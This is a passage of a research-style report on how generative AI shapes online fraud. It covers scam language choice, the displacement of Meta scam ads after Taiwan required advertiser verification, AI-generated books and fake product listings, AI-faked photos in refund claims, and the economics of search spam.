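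A likelier reason is that English already reaches most of the victims. South African banks and employers use it, and many people who speak another language at home read it comfortably. Suppose, using invented figures, that an English bank scam works on nine out of every ten isiZulu speakers who would fall for it in isiZulu. Translating it would add only one victim to every nine. If English worked on only one in ten potential victims in Japan, a Japanese version would bring in ten times as many as the English one. A language's value to a scammer therefore depends on how many victims can't be reached in a language already in use, and the number of speakers is a bad guide to that. An isiZulu message that claims to come from a bank might even look suspicious if the bank always writes in English.

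Low incomes and the difficulty of cashing out locally are weaker explanations for the choice of language, because they would discourage scams in English too. They might matter if the people who read only isiZulu are also the poorest. Afrikaans could help separate some of these reasons. It has 6.6 million home speakers and is close to Dutch, so AI models probably write it better than isiZulu. If poor AI writing is holding scammers back, Afrikaans scams should become common first. If English works well enough for scammers, both languages should stay rare in text scams even as models improve, and the protection would last longer than Collard expects.

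Poor moderation and a lack of complaints may also be hiding some isiZulu scams, and South Africa's small share of recorded AI incidents doesn't show whether such scams are rare. *South Africans’ street smarts blunt AI-enabled fraud* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the country accounts for 12 of the 1,618 cases in the AI Incident Database, with one of the 12 entered twice. Alistair Pugin, a local technology executive, attributed the low number to wariness learned from living with crime, along with low incomes and limited internet access. But South Africa has 0.7% of the cases and about 0.8% of the world's people, so its share may not be unusually low. The database contains only reported incidents, and several of the South African ones, such as lawyers citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, aren't fraud.

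### Taking a script to a new place

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that once a story works, scammers reuse it on other victims and in other regions with small changes. A demand for an unpaid road toll, for example, needs only a new road operator and a new amount. If this is right, most of the setup cost of entering a country comes from adapting a story that has already earned money elsewhere, and AI is well suited to that work.

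Ma and colleagues cite earlier work for this premise and don't measure it themselves. They looked at how often scams share equipment, using 102,054 reports from Scam Tracker, a public site run by the Better Business Bureau in North America. They linked reports that mentioned the same web domain, internet address, email address or phone number. More than 30% of the incidents belonged to a linked group. The largest group had 3,809 reports and included all 18 types of scam in the study, from fake job offers to sextortion.

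These links are good evidence that some operations run many different stories at once. They probably make this look more common than it is, because unrelated shops that use the same hosting company can share an internet address. Two of the addresses at the centre of one large group, for example, belonged to the shop-building service Shopify. The reports also come from one region, so they can't show how often a scam crosses into another language.

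CoGUI is a more direct example of reuse and also suggests its limits. Its users kept the same method and swapped one company's name for another's. When they sent campaigns to Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, they kept the same language and still aimed mainly at Japanese speakers. Proofpoint found that Darcula, another kit that Chinese-speaking criminals use, had much broader targets, including Americans who received texts about unpaid road tolls. Reuse across languages therefore does happen, but criminals used both kits against people in rich countries.

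Proofpoint's figure for Japanese is the only count of scams by language in these works. None of them gives a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026 in isiZulu, Slovene or any other small language, so the spread of AI-written scams into such languages is still a prediction.

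## What happened to scam ads when Taiwan required advertiser verification

Platforms don't publish the counts that would show fraud moving between countries, but in December 2025 Reuters described leaked documents in which Meta's staff had studied ads on Facebook and Instagram. They found that after Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, scam ads became rarer there, and the blocked ads ran more often in other countries. This is the clearest documented case of displacement in online fraud, and it didn't depend on generative AI.

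### From financial ads to all ads

At the time of the Reuters story, which Carrier Management reprinted, most advertisers on Meta's platforms needed only a user account. Opening one required a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. If nobody checks those details, a banned advertiser can sign up again.

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but its actions over the following months didn't satisfy the government.

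In 2024 the regulators went further and demanded that the major platforms verify every advertiser. They told Meta that it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. In 2025 Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations.

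Before Taiwan required advertiser verification, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one rule against false advertising or the sale of banned products, according to the company's internal count.

### Why one count fell 29% and another 96%

Meta found in tests that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the few markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that over about a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating someone fell by 94%.

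Both sets of figures can be right. The ministry counted two types of scam, while Meta's figure appears to cover scam ads in general. For example, if those two types made up a hypothetical 30% of all scam ads and fell by 95% while the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by 28.5%.

The ministry's results also reflected anti-scam measures besides verification. Taiwan had built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where people could report scam ads, and partnered with companies to detect them. Meta was trying to isolate the immediate effect of the identity check.

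That effect is limited because verification establishes who an advertiser is, not whether the offer is honest. According to one Meta analysis, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to total amounts, blocking all unverified advertisers would remove two-thirds of the problematic ads. The 29% suggests that many bad advertisers passed the check or found a way around it. According to the Reuters stories on the Pulitzer Prizes page, consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business reported that fraudsters used AI to make fake documents for such checks, and that buying someone else's ad account was "trivially easy".

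The ministry's figures depend on which ads its staff and software can find, and a platform can influence that, as Meta did in Japan. Japanese regulators used to judge the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads. Meta's staff learned the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up, until they found none for four days in a row. Meta says this wasn't misleading because the ads also disappeared from its platforms. Reuters names several countries where Meta later used the tactic, but not Taiwan. Still, a fall in scam losses would be better evidence than a fall in the number of scam ads that officials can find.

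Monthly losses to telephone and online fraud in Taiwan fell by 71% between August 2024 and July 2026, and the number of cases per month fell by 43%, according to a police dashboard cited in 蘇 (2026), *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* ("Meta's latest figures: 3.1 million scam ads removed in 2026"). The average loss per case therefore roughly halved. A drop in investment scams would produce this pattern, since they usually cost victims far more than fake shopping does. But these figures cover fraud of all kinds, on and off Meta's platforms, and compare only two months.

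Scammers also kept targeting Taiwan. Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there between 1 January and 13 July 2026, bringing the total since March 2024 to more than 10 million. That is roughly 480,000 a month, up from about 310,000 a month from March 2024 to the end of 2025. The increase could reflect more attempts or better detection, since Meta had also tightened its checks on high-risk advertisers. Removals can also rise while people see fewer scam ads, if Meta takes the ads down sooner.

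### How the ads moved

Reuters reported that many advertisers who place fraudulent ads choose more than one country. Meta's software then decides which users see the ad through an auction among advertisers. If Taiwan requires verification and the advertiser hasn't passed it, Meta doesn't show the ad in Taiwan. But the ad stays live, and the software shows it more often in the other countries the advertiser chose. According to a March 2025 document, in such cases "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and "This would go for harm as well."

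The fraudster doesn't have to notice that anything has changed. They chose to advertise in several countries before meeting the obstacle, and the advertising software then shifted their spending to the other countries because it was built to spend advertisers' budgets, whether or not the advertisers are legitimate. In the usual account of displacement, by contrast, a criminal meets an obstacle, looks for an easier target and decides that it is worth the trouble.

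Moving the same ad budget to other countries can even put a scam in front of more people. In an invented example, a scammer spends $1,000 a day in Taiwan, India and Brazil. Views cost $8 per thousand in Taiwan and $2 in the other two countries.

| | Spending before | Views before | Spending after | Views after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $400 | 50,000 | $0 | 0 |
| India | $300 | 150,000 | $500 | 250,000 |
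| Brazil | $300 | 150,000 | $500 | 250,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | 350,000 | $1,000 | 500,000 |

Taiwan loses 50,000 views of the scam, and India and Brazil gain 200,000. The scammer probably earns less, though. If the extra views in India and Brazil had been a better deal than the ones in Taiwan, the software should already have been buying them. Some scammers will stop because the campaign is no longer profitable, so some of the fraud should disappear. Financial harm could therefore fall even as more people see the scam.

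Countries that receive the displaced ads would have trouble noticing the increase. If verification stopped 29% of the $342 million in rule-breaking ads in Taiwan, it would remove about $100 million a year. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion worldwide in 2024. Even if all of that $100 million moved to other countries, it would raise their combined total by less than 1%, and if it spread evenly, each country would receive only a small part of it. A police force in Brazil couldn't detect that change in its crime figures, but Meta could detect it by following individual ads.

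### Meta's replies and the gaps in the leak

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". Reuters does not report that Meta denied its software had rerouted the ads.

Meta disputed the larger numbers. Stone said the estimate behind the $16 billion was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. According to The Media Leader, a trade publication, a Meta executive said that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of the company's revenue in 2024, or $5 billion to $7 billion. Adding $100 million from Taiwan would still increase that amount by only 1.4% to 2%. After an earlier Reuters story about Chinese advertisers, Stone accused the news agency of "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts" (Lazarus, 2025, *Former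 Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*).

The gaps in the leak matter more here than the dispute over totals. Reuters writes that Meta recouped "much of" the lost revenue, but gives no percentage and doesn't name the countries that received the ads, so we can't tell whether displacement was closer to 60% or 95%, or whether the ads went to places with weaker moderation. The evidence is also stronger for money than for victims. Meta's experiments tracked where the ads ran, and staff reasonably inferred that the harm would follow, but nobody seems to have counted victims in the receiving countries.

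Staff were writing for colleagues, and they concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally", which Meta had been avoiding because of the cost. This makes it less likely that they stressed the problem to help Meta argue that one country's rules only move scams around. In briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg, they warned that if enforcement in one country made fraud worse in others, regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

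### A reporter tries to buy a scam ad

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how hard it was to get a scam ad past Meta. The ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He reported that three agencies that resell access to ad accounts agreed to run the ads after being told they would break Meta's rules. Each charged $30 or less to sign up, plus a commission.

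Meta's system blocked Horwitz from targeting Taiwan or Singapore but allowed the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil. Engagement would be cheaper in India and Brazil, according to Meta's tools. The ads began running within about 20 minutes. Over a week, they reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told everyone who replied that the ad was a test.

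Meta's AI tool also offered ten variants of the ad, with generated people of different ethnicities and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz turned them down. A scammer would probably have accepted them, and gotten for free some of the adaptation that used to be part of the cost of entering a new market.

India had a verification rule by then, but it was narrower than Taiwan's. Meta's *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) says the company would enforce checks on securities and investment ads from as early as 28 July 2025, with timing that varied by advertiser. An ad promising 10% a week sounds like an investment ad, yet it ran. Perhaps the rule hadn't yet reached the accounts Horwitz used, or perhaps Meta's system didn't classify the ad as financial. The second possibility is a general weakness of rules that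 cover one type of ad, because the platform has to recognise the type before it asks for identification, and scammers have good reason to disguise it. Taiwan's first law had the same weakness, which Taiwan removed by requiring verification of all advertisers.

This test covered one ad campaign with a budget of about $300, run through agency accounts, whose ads a person is supposed to review before Meta removes them. It is therefore weak evidence of how often scams get through in general. It does confirm that the verification rules in Taiwan and Singapore stopped an advertiser who could reach almost anywhere else, though someone with forged documents might have got past them.

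### New rules in 2026

Meta has since extended verification, but not to all advertisers. In March 2026, it set a target for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). Whether an advertiser has to verify can depend on where it shows its ads, what it advertises and whether it has broken the rules before. Meta expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop".

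A target based on revenue leaves out a much larger share of advertisers than of revenue, because small advertisers are numerous and spend little. In November, Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, Sezen Yeşil, said that 50% of its advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) ("Meta aims to verify 90% of its advertisers"). It isn't clear whether Yeşil meant worldwide. A fraudster who splits a campaign among many accounts that each spend little would look like the advertisers that Meta regards as low-risk. Whether that works depends on how well Meta recognises risky ads without knowing who placed them.

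The European Union may close a much larger market to scam ads. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads that had generated billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It listed advertiser verification among the measures Meta could take. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would have been almost $10 billion on 2024 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

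Ads rerouted to Europe face weak safeguards. Between December 2025 and March 2026, European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads to Meta, TikTok and Google, and the platforms took down only 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

### Burglars and chip cards

Research on ordinary crime gives a more hopeful picture of what happens when one target becomes harder to attack. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), by the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as by improving locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or type of target. It had moved in 26% of them, and in 27% crime also fell outside the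 project, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime that the project prevented. Where crime moved, the increase nearby was generally smaller than the reduction, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

The same comparison works for fraud, where the displaced share is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at the original target, after allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. That allowance matters a great deal for payment cards. American banks and shops switched to cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, and from October 2015 a shop without a chip reader could be liable for losses from counterfeit cards. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that fraud on cards used in person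 fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

Dividing the rise by the fall gives a displaced share of about 150%, so displacement can't explain the whole rise. Online shopping was growing anyway, and more online payments bring more online fraud. A chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website, so some thieves surely switched to online fraud, but we can't work out how many from two annual totals.

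### When most of the fraud moves

Several things could explain why displacement looks limited in the crime studies and seems to have been substantial in Taiwan.

One is effort. A burglar who is put off by new locks has to find another neighbourhood, learn its routines and get there, and some won't bother. A thief who copied cards in person could buy stolen card numbers, but still had to learn how to commit fraud online. The Taiwanese ads moved without any effort by the fraudsters, so there was no point at which they might have given up.

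Criminologists have also long suggested that the benefits of a crackdown spread because offenders don't know exactly where it ends, so they avoid the surrounding streets too. Meta's ad system removes that uncertainty by showing buyers which countries are off limits, so a scammer has no reason to avoid Hong Kong just because Taiwan has become risky.

How many scam ads move to other countries also depends on how well the scam works there. An ad that promises 10% a week works in any country where people can read it. An ad in which a fake Taiwanese television host recommends shares on the Taipei stock exchange would do badly in Brazil, and its maker may never have targeted Brazil. So Taiwan's rule should have eliminated more of these ads instead of moving them elsewhere, and they may be a large part of the investment and impersonation ads that Taiwan's ministry counted. Generative AI weakens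 this protection, because a scammer can now replace the host, the language and the stock exchange for almost nothing. Future verification rules could therefore displace a larger share of scam ads than Taiwan's did in 2024.

Finally, a measure can block fraud in one place or act against the fraudsters themselves. Taiwan's verification requirement kept unverified ads out of Taiwan but left the accounts free to advertise in other countries. When Meta found a Tainan ad agency running large numbers of fake investment-expert ads, it disabled the accounts and shared what it knew with the government, and prosecutors and police then broke up the group, according to 蘇. Those accounts could no longer advertise in any country. The agency's clients could still look for another agency, but that would take effort. Similarly, Japanese phishing reports dropped after attackers lost hijacked home connections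 that they could have used to send phishing messages to any country.

If more countries adopt rules like Taiwan's one at a time, scammers might spend in ten countries what they would have spent across thirty, so each of those ten would see a larger increase in scam ads than Taiwan's neighbours did. Countries with little influence over Meta would probably be among the last to get protection. Displacement could therefore push fraud into markets that few people watch, even if no scammer sought them out. This is still a prediction, because only a few markets had mandatory verification when Meta ran its tests, and the large ones did not.

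## AI-generated books, listings and refund claims on marketplaces

A seller on a marketplace such as Amazon, Etsy or Taobao can use AI to write a book or to make pictures of a product that doesn't exist, and a buyer can use it to fake evidence of damage to get a refund. Books are the easiest case to measure, because researchers can count new titles and run AI detectors on the text. Books also show that a marketplace can fill up with AI-generated products even if most of them aren't fraudulent.

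### Ten million ebooks

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search to count new English-language ebooks. The monthly total stayed at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They drew a random sample of 331,360 titles, weighted to represent the ten million released from 2020 to 2025, and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through an AI detector. The share containing AI text rose from almost nothing among 2022 releases to 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

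Detectors make mistakes, and The Week's *When bots write books* describes novelists who were furious when detectors flagged their own writing as AI. But the release counts allow a rough check without a detector. If people had kept publishing as many books as in 2022 and AI accounted for all the growth, AI books would have made up 58% of releases in 2025, close to the detector's 53%. According to FlowingData, Amazon said its internal figures don't show growth on that scale but wouldn't share them.

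The table shows how much some of Amazon's 30 categories grew, comparing the busiest month of 2025 with the busiest month of 2022.

| Category | Growth | One of the seven largest? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1 times | No |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9 times | No |
| Self-help | 5.3 times | Yes |
| Computers and technology | 4.5 times | No |
| Romance | 3.1 times | Yes |
| Children's books | 2.4 times | Yes |
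| Crafts, hobbies and home | 1.6 times | No |
| Literature and fiction | 1.3 times | Yes |
| Education and teaching | 0.9 times | No |

Large and small categories grew at about the same rate, with median growth of 2.4 times in the seven largest and 2.3 times in the other 23, though the two fastest-growing categories were among the 23. Categories with a higher share of AI books tended to grow faster, and travel had both the highest share and the fastest growth. Most of the fast-growing categories were nonfiction, perhaps because a chatbot can more easily produce a passable guidebook than a passable novel.

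These categories are too broad to show whether AI books went to neglected subjects. "Travel", for example, combines guides to Paris with guides to towns that no publisher would bother to cover.

### What the extra books did to readers and authors

Most AI books find few readers. In the sample, they averaged about 6 customer ratings, compared with 83 for other books. Part of that gap exists because AI books are newer. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that an AI book would collect 61% fewer ratings over six years. Writers who turned to AI also tended to have done badly with their earlier books. Between AI and non-AI books by the same writer, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large.

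Even so, readers benefited from the AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond the price they pay) from each year's new ebooks, with and without the AI books. Their model infers how much readers value a book from how many people use it, and allows for similar books competing for the same readers. The AI books added 0.4% to the surplus in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. That is a small gain for a year in which 2.4 times as many books came out as in 2022, but it suggests that the new books are not all junk.

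The estimate doesn't measure how many of these books deceive people. It uses ratings as a stand-in for sales, so a buyer who felt cheated and left one star counts the same as a happy one. It also leaves out the time readers spend sifting through bad books. The blog Conversable Economist calls the wider choice a modest gain if readers can ignore the poor books with little effort. Ignoring them is probably harder on an obscure subject, where a book may have three reviews and no well-known rival.

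Authors may have done less well. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through an AI detector and matched them to daily Amazon sales. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. Those with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of sales, and 10% of the top-selling 5% of titles. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

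In the study, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold. This overstates how much earnings per book fell, because the sample has no books from before 2023, so the number on sale would have grown even if nobody had used AI. Revenue per book up to 90 days after release is a better measure. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, it fell in six of eight genres, and for novels with no AI text it fell in seven. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least, where novels without AI text earned 35% more. This pattern looks like crowding by AI books, but genres differ in many ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors were publishing more, which is compatible with each book earning less.

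Some AI novels made a lot of money, with the top one bringing in $643,000 from 80,431 sales within a year. These sales were in popular genres, as we would expect if cheap generation makes large markets more profitable as well as small ones. None of the novels in the study disclosed whether they contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it but doesn't pass this on to customers. Some readers would surely want to know, but they paid for a novel and got one, so most of these sales shouldn't be called fraud.

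### An invented herbalist

Deception is easier to see in a small subject where the author's expertise matters. Originality.ai, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 558 paperbacks published in the first nine months of 2025 in the "Herbal Remedies" section of Amazon's US site. It reported the results in *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*.

The company benefits from a high number. Its detector is also not the one used in the ebook study, so we can't directly compare 82% with 53%. The company scanned only sample pages and marketing text, and only for books with a paperback edition and an average rating of at least four stars. Those requirements excluded at least three-quarters of the section's new titles, probably including some of the worst books, so the share for the whole section could be higher.

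*The Natural Healing Handbook* topped the section for most of the summer. Originality.ai could find no trace of its author, "Luna Filby", of the organisation she said she had founded, or of the four experts whose praise appeared on the sales page. If they don't exist, the seller invented qualifications and endorsements to sell health advice, which is much closer to fraud than using a pen name or selling a romance novel without disclosing that AI wrote it. One customer who wanted help with blood sugar found a recipe whose instructions used different ingredients from those it listed.

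The book still averaged 4.7 stars across 518 reviews, and only one reviewer said it seemed to be AI-written. Some of the reviews may be fake, but many buyers of a beginner's guide are new to the subject and can't easily tell good herbal advice from bad.

When readers do complain, they can be wrong about AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used a language model to score 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. Two of the accused books came out before ChatGPT existed. The more useful complaints pointed to something others could check. A reviewer of *Herbal Synergies* wrote that the author didn't exist and that there were "photos of the wrong plants", a dangerous mistake for anyone who picks wild herbs. A book's average rating can hide such warnings. The title with the most accusations had 4.1 stars, although half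 of the critical reviews Dibia collected for it suspected AI.

Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025) describes a cookbook for people with kidney disease by "Ethan Neulife". Bellingcat's investigators found no sign of the author outside Amazon, and his portrait closely resembled an AI-made stock photo. This is good evidence that the author was fake, but it doesn't show that the recipes were bad. The listings later disappeared.

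### Seeds, stitches and picture books

Sellers have been using AI pictures to sell seeds for plants that don't exist. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don't Exist* found listings on eBay, Amazon and Etsy for flowers shaped like birds, butterflies and cat heads. In 2024 Snopes found that images of one such flower, "cat's eye dazzle", were AI-made and that seeds for it were on sale. Tangermann's *TikTok Accounts Are Using AI Slop to Sell Seeds* describes the same trick with hostas, a common leafy garden plant. Thousands of real hosta varieties exist, so a gardener can easily believe that a fake one is real.

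*Buyer Beware Reaches the Plant World*, a June 2026 post by UF/IFAS Extension, the University of Florida's advice service, describes a gardener who bought seeds for a hosta with vivid blue leaves, a plant that nobody could have supplied. Despite good care, only a few sprouted, and they turned out to be purslane. The service also saw a man who did receive the two cherry trees he had ordered online, but they came from a state with a very different climate and arrived dried out.

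According to 404 Media, the seed scam is older than AI image tools, but they have made it more widespread. Sellers could always edit photos. The delay between paying for seeds and seeing what grows protects the seller. By the time a seedling is recognisable as purslane, the refund deadline may have passed, and a gardener whose seeds never sprout may blame the soil.

A crochet pattern is a list of instructions in which each step has to fit with all the others. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Invasion of Knitting and Crochet* (2025) explains that AI often gets this wrong and can't test a pattern by making it, so some patterns are impossible to follow. A beginner could spend a weekend on one before realizing that the pattern is at fault, or might never realize it.

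In one Etsy listing that Bellingcat examined, the photos showed toy Highland cows of different shapes and materials, supposedly all made from the same pattern. The seller admitted in replies to complaints that the images were AI-generated. Such images mislead buyers even if the pattern works, because nobody has crocheted the cows they show. A bad pattern sold with a photo of the real result would not be deceptive in this way. Craft Industry Alliance, a trade group, searched Etsy for a raccoon crochet pattern and judged three of the top eight results to be definitely AI-made, though this was a single search for one animal.

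Some sellers use misleading pictures but describe the product more accurately in the text, which can make it harder for a disappointed buyer to get a refund. Bellingcat found listings with pictures of mugs that seemed to be carved from crystal, while the text said "crystal-like". Another seller's animal ornaments looked solid in the photos, but the title described them as two-dimensional. Bellingcat also warns that some sellers take down a listing when bad reviews come in, then post it again, which resets the complaint count, much like splitting a scam into small campaigns.

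Children's biographies don't quite fit the pattern of obscure subjects. In a week of searching, the news outlet Indicator found 517 nonfiction children's books on Amazon that appeared to be partly or wholly AI-generated, many of them about famous people. The books had obvious errors on their covers and prolific authors with AI-made portraits. Indicator suggests that fame is part of the appeal, because it attracts buyers and gives chatbots plenty of material to repeat. Amazon had removed 198 of the books by the time the article came out. The other 319 may have been within its rules, or it may not have finished checking them. Many of the 198 had probably stayed on sale because nobody had pointed them out.

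These cases show that deceptive listings exist in specialist subjects, and they show why buyers there struggle to spot them. None of them shows that such listings are more common there than among ordinary products such as phone chargers.

### Refunds without returns

Buyers can cheat sellers too. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms such as Pinduoduo and Taobao (one person had done both).

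On these platforms, the customer pays the platform directly. If something is wrong with the item, the customer complains in the platform's chat, usually with photos. An automated system monitors the chat and can approve a refund when certain keywords appear. Under a "refund-only" policy, the customer gets the money back and keeps the item. This makes sense for spoiled fruit, which would cost more to return than it is worth, but the merchant usually bears the loss and can't opt out.

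One platform worker said that their platform approved refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) more or less automatically and absorbed the loss. Another described refunds going through on the basis of two pictures. Platforms check claims more closely when the item is expensive or the account asks for refunds unusually often, and one worker thought that a person should generally handle refund-only claims.

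The rules rely on photos of damage being real. Interviewees described AI-made pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and plastic phone cases snapped in two. Some buyers commit refund fraud without AI, by ripping holes in clothes or breaking mirrors themselves. But a fake photo lets the buyer keep the item undamaged and make the same claim at another shop. One merchant found that someone had used a single doctored photo to claim compensation from four shops.

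The interviewees said they targeted expensive or perishable goods, not the tiny purchases we would expect if low review thresholds fully explained their choices. An expensive item brings in more money per claim, and nobody can establish afterwards what condition perishable goods arrived in. Fraudsters may care as much about whether a claim can be disproved as about whether anyone checks it.

These accounts come from people harmed by the fraud or from platform staff, and the researchers interviewed no fraudsters. Merchants have reason to suspect that refund claims are fake, and several said they couldn't prove it. The study is therefore much better evidence of how the fraud works than of how common it is. Zhang and colleagues also cite an international survey in which 57% of merchants said refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year, but that figure includes abuse without AI.

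### When proof costs more than the item

A fruit seller told the researchers that the profit on one order was about one yuan. If a customer gets a fraudulent refund on a 20-yuan order, the seller needs 19 more sales to make up the loss, but contesting the refund can still be a bad idea.

Like a company deciding which cases to review, a merchant gains from an appeal only if the item is worth more than the cost of appealing divided by the chance of winning. If the paperwork takes 10 yuan of someone's time and one appeal in four succeeds, appealing is worthwhile only for items above 40 yuan. For the 20-yuan fruit, the seller would spend 10 yuan to win back 5 on average. These numbers are invented, but 12 of the 17 merchants said that proving their case was far more burdensome than making a claim was for the customer. One merchant had security footage of every shipment and said that the platform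 accepted only very strong evidence. A video of the packing doesn't help a fruit seller much anyway, because fruit can spoil on the way.

The threat of a bad review discourages merchants from contesting refund claims. A low rating pushes a shop down the search results, and one merchant said that a single bad review cost more than the profit on several items, so it was easier to hand over the ten yuan. Platform staff also have little reason to contest claims. One said there was no reward for catching fraud, while others described pressure to close cases and reply quickly.

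### What merchants have tried

| Defence | What it can catch | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the damage is physically possible | A zip that supposedly fell off although the factory had sewn it in | Newer AI images show plausible damage |
| Asking for a video or more angles | Fakes that don't match from every side | Buyers refuse, or say they have thrown the item away |
| Running the photo through an AI detector | Careless fakes | One merchant's tool mostly looked for watermarks, which buyers can remove |
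| Checking the photo's hidden data on camera and time | Photos that didn't come from a phone | Fraudsters can alter or delete the data |
| Comparing photos with other sellers or searching for copies | Reused pictures | AI can make a new picture for every claim |
| Checking the customer's refund history | Repeat claimants | Fraudsters open new accounts, and a merchant sees only its own customers |
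| Offering a return or replacement instead of cash | Buyers who only want money | Postage can cost more than the item, and spoiled food can't go back |

Offering a return is probably the best of these defences for durable goods, because nobody has to judge whether a photo is real. Western Bid's *New scam scheme on Etsy* (2026) gives the same advice to Ukrainian sellers who have met the trick there, although the company makes money from handling returns. But Chinese platforms sometimes refund buyers before the parcel reaches the merchant, and some buyers then have the courier turn it around. Others send back a counterfeit.

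Zhang and colleagues suggest printing a random pattern or a code for each shipment on the packaging, so that a photo has to match a particular order. This would stop people from reusing one picture at several shops, but not a buyer who photographs the real item next to its code and asks an AI tool to add mould. A live video would be harder to fake, but fraudsters already have software that feeds false images into a phone's camera, and merchants can't force customers to film anything.

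Platforms could also compare photos across shops without sharing customers' details, by exchanging digital fingerprints of the images. Ten of the 29 interviewees thought that privacy rules hindered a shared fraud database. Without one, a buyer caught on one platform can start again on another. Zhang and colleagues also found refund-only rules outside China, including at Amazon, eBay, Walmart and Temu. Amazon already uses automated checks against refund fraud.

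## Search spam on rarely searched topics and in small languages

A seller of fake seeds needs a marketplace, which can take the listing down, but anyone can put up a web page, and a search engine may send it readers for free. Search spammers publish pages to attract those readers, whether or not the pages are useful. Most search spam isn't fraud, but pages with false customer-service numbers lead directly to theft.

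### What a visitor is worth

Spammers can earn money from advertising or affiliate links on their pages. They can also sell leads to businesses, such as the contact details of people who want a loan or a plumber. Or they can steer visitors into a scam.

A page can easily rank high for a rarely searched query because few other pages try to answer it, but it will get few visitors. Suppose a page about replacing the belt in a discontinued bread machine gets ten visitors a month, and advertisers pay 2 cents for each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The page earns 20 cents a month. If a writer charged $20 for it, the page would take 100 months, more than eight years, to earn that back, and by then few people may still own the machine. If an AI model wrote it for one cent, the page would earn that back in a day and a half.

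Most spam pages probably get no visitors at all, which makes the difference matter even more.

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10,000 pages | $200,000 | $100 |
| Monthly earnings if every page gets ten visitors | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 100 months | 1.5 days |
| Monthly earnings if one page in 50 gets ten visitors and the rest get none | $40 | $40 |
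| Time to recover the cost | 417 years | 2.5 months |

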